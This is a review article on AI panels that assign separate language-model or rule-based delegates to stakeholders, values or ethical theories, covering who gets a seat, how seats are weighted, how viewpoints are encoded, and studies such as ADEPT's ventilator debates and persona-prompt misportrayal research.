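# AI Panels That Speak for Different Stakeholders in Moral Decisions

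## Panels of agents that speak for different parties

An AI panel for moral decisions is a computer system that gives each party to a decision, or each ethical outlook on it, a separate agent and then combines the agents' outputs into one. Researchers have proposed or built such panels for smart homes, hospital triage, clinic timetables, transit planning and public policy. They hope that when people disagree about what is right, a system that keeps their positions separate at first will treat them more fairly than one that blends the positions from the start.

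Most recent panels run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, which lets them answer a question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to adjust what it does next. It describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls outside tools and keeps the loop going. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a more demanding definition that requires plans, many steps, and little or no human oversight. Agents on moral panels often do much less than either definition requires. They read a description of the case, state a position, perhaps reply to one another, and stop.

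A delegate is an agent that speaks for one stakeholder, value or ethical theory. A stakeholder is a person, group or institution affected by the decision or accountable for it. A panel consists of all the delegates for one decision.

### The four parts of a panel

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) imagine a house whose internal cameras detect signs of marijuana in a teenager's room. The house can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the local law each have a delegate inside the system.

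Those three names make up the roster, the list of delegates on the panel and the weight each has. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe a policy tool in which either a language model proposes the roster or the user supplies it. They warn that no later stage can recover a perspective missing from the roster.

Each delegate then needs an encoded viewpoint. The smart home uses no language model and encodes each viewpoint as a handful of formal rules, each tagged with the value it serves. One of the parents' rules requires the house to alert them to bad behaviour (responsibility), while one of the law's rules requires it to alert the police to illegal behaviour (legality). Systems that use language models usually rely on a persona prompt, a written instruction telling the model whose viewpoint to take. Other methods include training small models on the writings of particular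 communities (*Modular Pluralism*, 2024) and letting an agent look up documents about an ethical framework while it negotiates (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, 2026).

The exchange is what the delegates learn about one another's positions before the panel finishes, which can be nothing. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had delegates for a clinic's intake staff, care providers and schedulers rate the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. In one version, the delegates saw each other's scores over three rounds. In another, they also saw justifications and objections. In a third, the computer simply averaged the scores.

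The last part is the combination rule, the procedure for turning the delegates' positions into one output. This may involve weighing arguments, counting votes, looking for a bargain or taking an average. Liao and colleagues reject a plain yes-or-no majority poll for their house, because the stakeholders may reason from different ethical theories and because the house should be able to explain its choice. A complete design also needs a fallback in case the delegates reach no agreement.

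### What a delegate stands for

The parents in the smart home are an affected party. They have interests, and a designer can ask them whether their delegate represents them well.

Nobody can ask an ethical theory whether an agent represents it accurately, so the agent has to be judged against texts and the views of philosophers, who disagree about what the theory implies. Chaki and colleagues used such agents in a simulated hospital, where an agent assigned a framework such as utilitarianism or care ethics negotiated over intensive-care beds and ventilators.

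A delegate can also stand for a single value, such as privacy. This approach draws on value pluralism, which *VALUEFLOW* (2026) defines as the view that there are several moral values, which can conflict and do not reduce to one master value. A privacy delegate can report that an option reduces privacy, but it has no basis for judging how much privacy is worth giving up for safety, so the combination rule has to set that trade-off.

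Designs often give an agent both a demographic identity and an explicit conceptual framework, as *KITA AI* does for each of its agents. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) presents care ethics, deontological ethics (the ethics of duty) and pragmatic ethics to students as personas aged 19 to 26, each with a gender, a major and a writing style. This mixture makes an agent livelier, but its objections are harder to interpret because they could come from the theory or the imagined person.

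The purpose of the whole panel is similarly blurred between resolving conflict and handling moral uncertainty. The parents and the law can conflict even when each is entirely certain of its position. Moral uncertainty arises when a single decision-maker doesn't know which ethical theory is right, even with all the facts. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers a simulated "moral parliament" for both problems, with delegates that represent ethical theories in proportion to how likely each theory is to be true.

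A panel that represents stakeholders can use the same machinery as one that represents moral theories, but the weights mean something different. Someone who gives utilitarianism 40 per cent is reporting a degree of belief, which a good argument should change. A family's weight on a housing panel represents its claim to a hearing, which does not shrink because the other delegates find the family unconvincing. Persuasion also has a different effect. An uncertain person whose utilitarian side gives way to a better argument has learned something, but a family whose delegate gives way when the family itself would not has lost its representative.

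### Why agreement is weaker evidence on moral questions

Much of the technology behind these panels comes from multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a language model criticise one another's answers to factual or mathematical questions. Chaki and colleagues note that this earlier work largely aimed to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. Researchers can compare the final answers with an answer key to check whether the answers the copies agree on tend to be correct.

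Moral panels have no answer key. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, notes that maths and coding problems often have objectively correct answers, while moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. Boresta and colleagues, who work on clinical decisions, likewise have no external reference for checking the weights their delegates produce, and they caution that agreement among agents is "not necessarily informative".

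Chaki and colleagues give a formal test for whether ethical frameworks disagree about how to allocate something. Each framework scores every feasible allocation with a welfare function. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing, the Rawlsian function (after the philosopher John Rawls) takes the wellbeing of the worst-off person, and the egalitarian function falls as inequality rises. A problem passes the test, and is called "non-degenerate", when no single allocation maximises all the functions. Sharing a cake among five people who differ only in hunger fails because, they argue, any reasonable framework gives hungrier people larger slices. They construct a six-person version that passes, in which one person is diabetic and is harmed by more than a small portion, and another gets no benefit from a share below a minimum size.

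The definition implies that, in a non-degenerate case, at least one framework ranks some other allocation above whichever one the delegates agree on. The delegates may have reached a fair compromise, or one of them may have stopped representing its framework, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

### What the panel produces

Some systems return a verdict. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two agents discuss an everyday quarrel from an internet forum and choose among five labels: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the story gives too little information to judge. Neither agent speaks for a stakeholder, but the output is a verdict, as in the smart home, where the system must act.

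Other systems advise a human who makes the final decision. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues call theirs "a deliberation-support tool, not a decision procedure", and add that nobody should treat its output as a consultation with the population. Their tool can also give policymakers a map of the disagreement, showing who is affected, which proposals survive objection, the rationale behind each position and how the proposals fare under several value systems. They count the delegates' failure to converge as a result worth reporting. A panel whose delegates don't agree has therefore failed if it had to return a verdict, but may have succeeded if its purpose was to map the disagreement.

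### Several delegates or one model

The obvious alternative to a panel is a single model instructed to consider everyone. *SEED-SET* (2026) takes this approach to a power-allocation problem. It gives one language model the objectives of policymakers, utility operators, a community advocate and market operators, and has it pick the scenarios that best lead to a fair compromise among them. A panel takes more model calls and more design effort, so choosing one needs to be justified.

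That argument starts from the premise that a single model leaves out people and considerations. For *MOREBENCH*, experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, and the researchers scored models' reasoning on 500 of them. The models satisfied between 32 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69 per cent (Qwen3-235B) of the items about identifying what matters in a case, and GPT-5 satisfied 56 per cent. In a dilemma about AI for mental-health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may overlook less. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reviews evidence for one cause, namely that training a model on human ratings of its answers pushes it towards majority views. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) finds that when a dilemma divides people, models rely on a narrower set of values than people do.

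The best counterargument comes from the same paper, which found that a prompting technique that encourages one model to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the gap. If a better prompt fixes the omission, the omission isn't a reason to build a panel. A panel may not fix it anyway, since a model that leaves the patients out of its reasoning can also leave them out when it proposes who should be on the panel. And if a human chooses the parties to represent, the human can list them in a single prompt instead.

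So the argument also requires that a model represent one viewpoint more faithfully than it balances five, and the evidence for this is discouraging. When *MOREBENCH* told models to reason within a named theory, they averaged about 65 per cent on Kantian duty ethics and on utilitarianism, but 58 on Aristotle's ethics of character and 57 on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which grounds morality in agreement between self-interested parties. A panel with a delegate for each theory would therefore represent some better than others from the start. The Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 agents that Chaki and colleagues tested did not consistently follow their assigned frameworks. *AGORA* (2026), a simulation of transit planning with stakeholder agents, lists further risks from earlier studies, including personas that drift from turn to turn and demographic instructions with weak or unstable effects. *Evaluating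 Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) used persona prompts to draw out more perspectives and still found the rarer ones under-represented, and delegates that share a base model probably miss the same perspectives.

Defenders of panels also claim that discussion between the agents adds something. Chaki and colleagues report that two agents' joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone. But in the clinic study, which used Qwen3.5 models, discussion could erase or even reverse the differences between roles, while plain averaging kept them. This is a serious objection to letting delegates talk, but a much weaker objection to using delegates at all, because one can still collect their positions separately and combine them mechanically.

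The remaining premise is that a panel's decisions are easier to trace. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) argues that keeping stakeholders separate, as the smart-home design does, makes the system more flexible and modular, and that the design's use of argumentation may make decisions easier to explain to a human. This is persuasive for delegates made of explicit rules, because anyone can follow which rule defeated which. A transcript of language models talking is a less reliable guide, because what the models wrote may not be what determined the result. A single model can also be adjusted in some of the same ways. For example, *SEED-SET* removed cost from the utility operators' objectives and looked at how the chosen scenarios changed.

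Direct comparisons of finished answers settle little. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), human annotators and GPT-4 compared responses to 100 moral scenarios, and the role-based system did clearly better than a plain model at reflecting pluralistic values. However, two of the annotators were co-authors, and agreement among annotators was modest (0.378 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The plain model is also the wrong baseline, because a panel has to outperform a single model with the same roster in its prompt and the same computing budget.

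### A constructed case: who gets the flats

The following case is an invention, and so are its numbers. A housing charity has a few vacant flats and a long waiting list. Its AI system must recommend one of three ways to allocate them:

- A, greatest need first.
- B, a weighted lottery, in which everyone on the list enters the draw but some have better odds than others.
- C, longest wait first, which is the charity's current practice.

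The panel has five delegates, who start with equal weight. They accept the same facts about every household on the list and disagree only about what would be right. Each delegate scores the options from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) according to the viewpoint it represents.

| Delegate | A: greatest need first | B: weighted lottery | C: longest wait first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 10 | 6 | 0 |
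| Health service | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Families long on the list | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Tenants' association | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Housing office | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Every option is at least one party's first choice. A score of 6 from the caseworkers' delegate may not reflect the same strength of preference as a 6 from the tenants' association.

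## Who gets a delegate

The housing panel has a delegate for families who have waited a long time, but none for households that joined the list last month after losing their homes. These households would probably do best under option A, yet only the caseworkers and the health service represent their interests on the panel. Whoever wrote the roster chose which groups would have a delegate before any delegate had stated a position.

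In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) uses "standing" to mean whose ethical views a system takes into account. He argues that designers cannot leave the system to decide who has standing, because any process for deciding already has members and rules. In the United States, for example, men voted on whether women could vote. Existing voters also have a motive to refuse new ones, because each new vote reduces the weight of their own, as Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*.

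### Tests for inclusion

Under the broadest test, everyone the decision affects gets a delegate. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini gives counterexamples to this test as a rule for democratic decisions. A person's choice of spouse deeply affects the suitors they reject, and a university's choice of lecturer affects the candidates, yet neither group should take part in the decision. Defenders reply that the test applies only within the limits of people's rights, such as the right to choose whom to marry. Valentini doubts that this reply succeeds, because a small hiring committee with outside experts can be a good arrangement even though it leaves out most of the affected department.

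Valentini thinks the test is a better guide to whose interests decision-makers should consider than to who should decide. A panel can apply that distinction by letting some delegates raise objections but not vote. She holds that no general test works and that the purpose of the practice determines who should decide. By that standard, applicants for charity flats have a stronger claim to a delegate than applicants for a lectureship, because the flats exist to benefit the people who apply for them.

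A legal test gives a delegate to everyone with a legal right or duty in the matter. It is easy to apply, but it leaves out people the law overlooks. A homeless family, for example, may have no legal claim to a charity's flats. Business theory has an even narrower test, which counts only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* contrasts this with a wide definition that covers anyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by it. The narrow test would give delegates to the charity's donors but not to the people it houses.

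Another possible test is whether someone is able to object. If this means being able to speak up, the test excludes infants. If it means having reasonable grounds that someone else could state, the test includes infants and correctly excludes the rejected suitor, who is affected but has no reasonable complaint. The drawback is that somebody must judge which complaints are reasonable before the panel meets.

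| | Affected? | Legal right or duty? | Able to object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | Yes | Mostly not | Only through a proxy |
| Animals | Yes | Rarely; the duties fall on humans | Only through a proxy |
| The system's manufacturer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A group that rejects others' rights | Often | Often | Yes, though perhaps not on reasonable grounds |

The manufacturer does best on these tests, which is a reason not to apply them mechanically. It has some claim to a seat, since it may be liable for what the system does and its engineers may know best how the system fails. *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI, keeps the developer as one of only four stakeholders for both a medical diagnosis system and a hiring system. But the developer's role there is to provide information about harms, whereas a seat on a panel that decides would give a share of the verdict to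 a firm that may also have written the combination rule. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". A delegate that can speak but not vote seems a better fit for the manufacturer.

It is harder to decide whether groups that reject other people's rights should get a delegate. Baum considers excluding antisocial people, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting, but a designer would then have to define who counts as antisocial, and past definitions of madness now seem mistaken. A designer could instead let these groups have delegates but limit the options the panel considers. If a residents' group wanted the charity to turn refugees away, its delegate could still argue about noise and building work, but a ban on refugees would not be an option. This works less well when the group supports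 a lawful option for a hostile reason.

### Delegates for absent parties

Baum argues for including future people because they could vastly outnumber those alive today, given that the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years. Baum adds that the living give them little weight, so a system that learns only from the present generation will probably neglect them. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions proxies as a way to represent future people.

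*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI representatives that reproduce how people would vote, which researchers can check against surveys, from "trustees" that pursue people's best interests even against their immediate preferences. Future people and animals have no stated preferences to follow, so their delegate has to be a trustee, and whoever writes its persona prompt decides what is good for them.

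Other parties are absent only because nobody invited them. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried language-model personas at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and the assembly included no staff or local residents. During a one-hour session, a GPT-4o tool transcribed the conversation and invented three missing stakeholders. It was instructed to give at least one of them little interest in sustainability. The students read the biographies, chose a persona, and saw what it disagreed with and what it thought the discussion had missed. The tool could also draft a question for the assembly's expert panel from that persona's perspective.

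Several personas were small-business owners worried about costs, and some groups asked the experts versions of these personas' questions. The groups did not ask most of the generated questions, and students found some generic or redundant. The students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had taken part in other discussions that day, so Fulay and Roy do not attribute the change to the tool.

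One student warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". That seems right for this assembly, since the university could have invited its own facilities staff. The researchers also didn't ask business owners or staff whether the personas represented them. The tool did get students to consider people they had overlooked, which is a good reason to use it when deciding whom to invite.

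Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, doubts that language models can represent absent people at all, because a delegate would have to weigh trade-offs as those people do. He cites Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who compared 54 models with 526 participants in human deliberations. They measured whether those who agreed about the considerations also agreed about what to do, and people averaged 0.34 while the models averaged 0.18. The result is weaker than the averages suggest, since people consistently outperformed only 23 of the 54 models. The study also tested models without customization, so it is weak evidence about a delegate with a carefully researched persona prompt.

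### Who writes the list

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe KITA AI, a September 2026 policy tool whose first compulsory module is an "Agent Builder". When the user leaves the roster to the language model, the model reads the policy scenario and proposes which demographic differences matter and which value system each persona should be based on. An optional module can search the web for background beforehand. The roster is supposed to include at least "the prominent conflicting voices", which favours parties who are already prominent.

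The modules run in sequence, and each uses the record built by the earlier ones, so an omission carries through to the later modules. In the debate, delegates make proposals and attack one another's arguments, and the system works out which proposals survive. A party without a delegate makes no proposals and raises no objections, so a plan it could have defeated may go through unopposed. The final module assesses the results under several value systems, which might reveal a harm to the missing party, but it can assess only the proposals the debate produced. If somebody notices who is missing, the remedy is to correct the roster and start again, which takes minutes.

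*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) tries to automate the search for missing parties. The search starts with developers, designers, decision-makers, end-users and regulators. A language model takes on each role and names others whom the system significantly affects or who influence it, then does the same for each new role. The program merges roles with similar meanings to keep the list from growing without limit. Three of the five starting roles belong to people who build or deploy the system, so the search begins mostly from their side.

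Evidence on how well models identify stakeholders is mixed. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) asked ChatGPT to identify the stakeholders in a NASA mission and compared its answers with a reference list of 12. ChatGPT found about seven on average, and which ones it found varied between attempts. It always left out environmental factors, although the prompt said they could be stakeholders. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) reports much better results from a version of GPT-3.5, whose lists for debate topics agreed closely with human judgement and missed few groups. But the prompt defined a stakeholder as "a group of people", so the study did not test whether the model would overlook a river or a herd. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may produce fuller lists. Even so, a list that matches human judgement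 will also leave out the stakeholders that people overlook.

### How much each seat counts

Equal seats favour small parties and whichever side the designer has divided into more roles. On the housing panel, where A and C are tied, splitting "families long on the list" into families with children and older applicants would give C a third supporter without adding anyone to the list. *ECHO*'s diagnosis roster has four members: patients, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. With equal votes, the developer and the institution would hold half the total.

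Weighting delegates by the number of people they represent removes the reward for splitting a group. Suppose that the tenants' association has 300 members, the long-waiting families include 60 people, and the other three delegates speak for 40 staff between them. The two delegates that put C first then hold 90 per cent of the weight. Headcounts favour large groups even when the decision matters little to them, and most of these tenants already have homes. If future people were counted, they could outvote everyone alive. Headcounts also reward anyone who can change the numbers, and Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* extends this danger to fertility policy and genocide.

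Weighting by stake favours those with most to gain or lose, so the tenants' association would get less weight and the waiting families more. The caseworkers' weight depends on whom their delegate speaks for. They have little at stake as employees, but if their delegate represents the households in urgent need, whom no other delegate speaks for, the stake is large. The more weight that delegate gets, the better A's chances. Somebody also has to measure the stakes, and every party has a reason to exaggerate its own.

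Weighting delegates by credence, the degree of belief someone has in a theory, suits panels of ethical theories. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions doesn't increase its total weight, because the versions share the original credence. The method favours whatever the person supplying the credences already believes, and a theory without a delegate counts as certainly false. For instance, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler set out to simulate a moral parliament with AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, but none for care ethics or any religious tradition.

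### Two panels, one dilemma

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, tested the effect of changing only the roster of delegates. His system, ADEPT, ran two debates with six delegates each, all using the May 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 model. A persona prompt gave each delegate a core principle, typical questions, criteria for deciding and a list of forbidden moves. The delegates made opening statements, rebutted one another and voted by secret ballot.

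In the scenario, an English health system expects 58 patients who are eligible for a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The delegates chose among four policies:

1. Treat the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and allow staff to move a ventilator from a patient who worsens to someone else.
2. Rank patients by the same survival score and hold a lottery if there is a tie for the last ventilator, with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff.
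3. Allocate once by the initial score and never withdraw a ventilator in order to reallocate it.
4. Follow policy 1, but add a point for essential workers.

The two panels had four delegates in common. The first also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the second had a Kantian deontologist and a legal adviser instead.

| Delegate | Vote on first panel | Vote on second panel |
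|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | 2 | 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Consequentialist | 1 | 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | 2 | 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | 2 | – |
| Care ethicist | 2 | – |
| Deontologist | – | 3 |
| Legal adviser | – | 2 |

Policy 2 won both times by four votes to two. Zohny writes in the abstract that the new membership changed the final positions of four continuing delegates, but his vote tables show that only three switched. The disability-rights advocate voted for policy 2 both times.

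The reasons did change between the two panels. On the first, the Catholic bioethicist objected that taking a ventilator from one patient to benefit another came too close to intentional killing, and the care ethicist worried about losing families' trust. The consequentialist answered that policy 1 would save six to nine more lives. On the second panel, the legal adviser claimed that no English authority supported withdrawing treatment solely to reallocate it. The consequentialist now took lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust into account, and favored policy 2. The deontologist rejected policy 2 because its extra lottery tickets denied people equal respect.

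The votes shifted more between the two panels than the winner alone shows. The first panel split four to two over whether staff could take a ventilator from one patient to give to another. On the second, nobody voted for a policy that allowed it. Policies 2 and 3 both rank patients by initial prognosis, and the delegates took both to rule out such withdrawals, although the text of policy 2 doesn't mention them. The virtue ethicist therefore switched between two similar policies, while the nurse and the consequentialist reversed their positions on the main issue.

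It is uncertain whether the new members caused this. Zohny ran each panel once, with a setting that lets the model's answers vary, so repeating the first debate might also have produced different votes. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he links the nurse's switch to the legal adviser's warnings, but the nurse's quoted reasons concern the bond with the patient. The unchanged verdict is no stronger as evidence, because Zohny suggests that o3 may lean towards options that look equitable, whoever is on the panel.

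### Theories as delegates

None of ADEPT's eight delegates was a patient or a relative. Five represented ethical or religious outlooks, and critics can fairly call these caricatures. Real people mix duties, consequences and loyalties, but the deontologist was instructed not to treat consequences as decisive. Zohny concedes that the debates have a "philosophical neatness" missing from real dilemmas, and that the consequentialist put figures on lost trust without any data.

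Flechtner offers indirect evidence that persona prompts exaggerate differences. In a pilot of 60 deliberations with two models, he grouped real citizens' survey answers into five clusters per topic and wrote a persona prompt for each cluster. With these prompts, the average distance between delegates' answers rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, whereas human assemblies start at about 18.8. Using one delegate per cluster probably explains part of the excess, because it leaves out people who fall between clusters.

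The reply is that a theory delegate is meant to expose considerations, so it needn't resemble anyone. Zohny calls ADEPT an "ethical laboratory", and a delegate that pursues one principle relentlessly may raise objections that a more balanced delegate would soften. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the voters in a formal voting procedure need not be people. Philosophers of science treat theoretical virtues as voters that rank scientific theories.

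This reply works when the panel's output is a list of considerations. It is much weaker when theories and people vote together, as they did in ADEPT, because an outvoted patient may lose a ventilator, while a theory has no stake in the outcome. Baum and Slavkovik separate moral aggregation from social aggregation in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, and a panel can do the same by using theories as sources of arguments and giving votes only to the affected parties. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* mentions another arrangement, in which people first vote on principles that are then used to rank the options. The designer would still have to decide who votes on the principles.

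## How a viewpoint is encoded in a delegate

Once the roster includes the long-waiting families, designers still have to build them a delegate that can respond to proposals nobody foresaw. Designers can write the viewpoint down as rules, a numerical score or a persona prompt. They can also train a model on a community's texts, or have a model work from one person's stated opinions.

### Rules and scores

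The delegates in Liao and colleagues' smart home use rules called norms. For each new case, the program looks for norms whose conditions match the facts. The actions those norms require become the delegate's position, which the panel can treat as an argument for or against other positions. On the housing panel, the families' delegate might have a norm that anyone with five years on the list goes ahead of anyone with less.

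This norm gives no clear answer about a family that left the list for a year while a parent was in hospital, because nobody specified whether the earlier years count. It can also give an answer the families would reject, such as giving the only wheelchair-accessible flat to a household that doesn't need it. Both failures are fairly easy to diagnose, since anyone can read the norm that applied or see that none did. But fixing each one requires another norm, and somebody has to predict the next exception before it arises.

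A designer can also encode a viewpoint as a function that scores outcomes, instead of as a list of norms. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, write this function as g(ω, θ), the payoff a participant gets from an outcome ω, where θ stands for the participant's preferences. A designer might write the function by hand, giving the families' delegate one point for each flat that goes to a household with a five-year wait. The program counts only these points when it scores a proposal, so this delegate would give full marks to a plan that put every long-waiting family at the top of a building without a lift.

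A designer can also train a model to produce the score. Jarrett and colleagues used a small language model to score how strongly a particular participant would agree with a proposed statement. The model can handle proposals in ordinary language, and its score can express strength of preference, which a norm cannot. But the model gives no reason for the score, which looks just as precise when the proposal is nothing like the model's training data.

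### Persona prompts

A persona prompt describes the viewpoint in a few sentences, and the language model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. The delegate can therefore respond to almost any case, but the model may fill the gaps with other people's ideas about the stakeholder rather than the stakeholder's own views.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models instructed to take on an identity answer more like people with that identity or like outsiders imitating them. The study included 3,200 people in the United States and four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna 7B. It covered 16 identities across race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from people with that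 identity, 100 from outsiders imitating them and 100 from each model. They then compared the answers using six measures of similarity.

For a question about what life is like for the group, applying six measures to four models gave 24 comparisons per group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of these for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The researchers also asked two questions where identity was relevant but not the subject, such as one about the respondent's thoughts on immigration. On these, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision, but only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

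When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Wang and colleagues trace such answers to the training data. Online text is rarely labeled with who wrote it, so a model learns what to associate with "blind person" largely from passages about blind people, many written by sighted people.

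If this explanation is right, the designer is a poor judge of a persona prompt. A housed designer will find a delegate for homeless applicants convincing if it reproduces what housed people imagine homeless people think.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models flatten groups, giving answers that vary less than those of real members. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which favours the typical answer and loses differences within a group, such as those between Black women and White women. A delegate that must state a single position flattens its party however the designer builds it. The models' flattening does further harm when a designer runs the same persona many times to estimate how opinion divides within a party, because the runs will make the party look more united than it is.

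Giving the model a name that signals identity, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought its answers closer to group members' answers than the label "Black man" did, and making the output more random widened the range of answers. Neither change closed the gap, and a name can't convey an experience such as spending six years on a housing list. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models that learn in the same way from online text, but they make no claim about models trained differently.

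### Models trained on a community's texts

A designer can also train a model on what a community's members write, instead of describing the community. The viewpoint is then encoded in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Modular Pluralism* trains six versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media, and calls each version a "community model".

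When a question arrives, all six community models write a comment on it. A larger model, which needs no retraining, then uses the comments in one of three ways:

- **It summarises them all.** The larger model reads the question and the six comments together and writes an answer that draws on them.
- **It follows one.** The user names a value or a group, and the larger model picks the comment that best reflects it and answers on that basis.
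- **It blends probabilities.** The larger model reads one comment at a time, and the program records how likely it then is to choose each possible answer. The program averages these probabilities, weighting each community by, for example, its share of the population.

Suppose three comments leave the larger model 90, 50 and 20 per cent likely to answer yes, and the communities have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The blended probability of yes is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.04, or 64 per cent.

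The researchers compared this system with three alternatives: the larger model alone, the larger model prompted to reflect diverse values, and a version that sent each question to a single community model. They tested the summaries on Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations that lists the values at stake in each, and counted how many of those values the summaries reflected. With Llama 2 13B, the system's summaries reflected 27.8 per cent more listed values than the best alternative, and with ChatGPT they reflected 50.3 per cent more.

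The results for following one viewpoint were weaker. In one test, the system had to classify whether a given value supported an action, opposed it or could go either way. ChatGPT scored 73.0 per cent with the community models and 65.9 per cent with the diversity prompt. Without the either-way cases, the scores were 85.5 and 85.1 per cent, so most of the benefit came from recognising those cases. In another test, the system had to give a particular American group's most common answer to a survey question. ChatGPT was right 56.4 per cent of the time with the community models and 53.1 per cent without them, so even with the models, a delegate this accurate would misreport its own group's most common answer more than four times in ten.

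The researchers tested blending on national survey answers and on MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios with two possible actions each. They report improvements of at least 10.9 per cent on these tests. But for MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, the correct result was by definition an even split between the two actions, and people may not divide evenly. All these figures date from 2024. The larger models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and ChatGPT families.

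Adding a community to this design is easy because a new model can be added without changing the others. Finding texts from that community is harder. Political camps produce many, and the system's largest gains on the survey questions came when the group was a political party. The families on the charity's list probably have no newspaper. Even where a community has one, its journalists may not share their readers' views.

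### Roles written for the case

A community model trained on political news may also be of little use for a medical decision. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) therefore replaces the fixed communities with personas that a language model generates for each case. Its system, EthosAgents, generates six personas, each with a name, core value, ethical framework, right or duty, emotion and stakeholder role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and speaks for public health systems. A language model comments on the case as each persona, and a main model then either summarises the comments, follows one of them or blends the resulting probabilities.

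The researchers tested the system on VITAL, a collection of health dilemmas and survey questions. The table gives the percentage of relevant values that each system's summaries covered.

| Main model | Unmodified | *Modular Pluralism* | Roles written for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
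| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

The fixed communities reduced coverage for six of the seven main models, which suggests that using poorly suited delegates can be worse than using none. The roles written for the case always did better than the fixed communities, but Gemma and ChatGPT covered more values with no delegates. Even the best combination missed more than half of the values on the list.

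It is less clear that tailoring the roles to the case explains their advantage. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and newer model than Mistral-7B, wrote the personas, so the comments may have improved partly because a stronger model helped to produce them. When the researchers reran the older system on some of its original tests, using Llama 2 13B, it scored 34.5 per cent at following a viewpoint, against 37.7 for the new system. The paper on the older system had reported averages of at least 40 per cent on every test of this kind with the same main model, so the rerun may have used harder cases or a less favourable set-up.

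These delegates are also persona prompts, so they have the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found. They are harder to check, too, because there is no real group of Public Health Stewards whose answers could be compared with theirs.

### Modelling one person

A delegate for an individual can at least be compared with that person. One standard is imitation, which requires the delegate to be as likely as the person to write any given thing in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict, because much of what people write makes no difference to the decision. Checking imitation one step at a time can also be too lax, since small differences may add up over several rounds of discussion.

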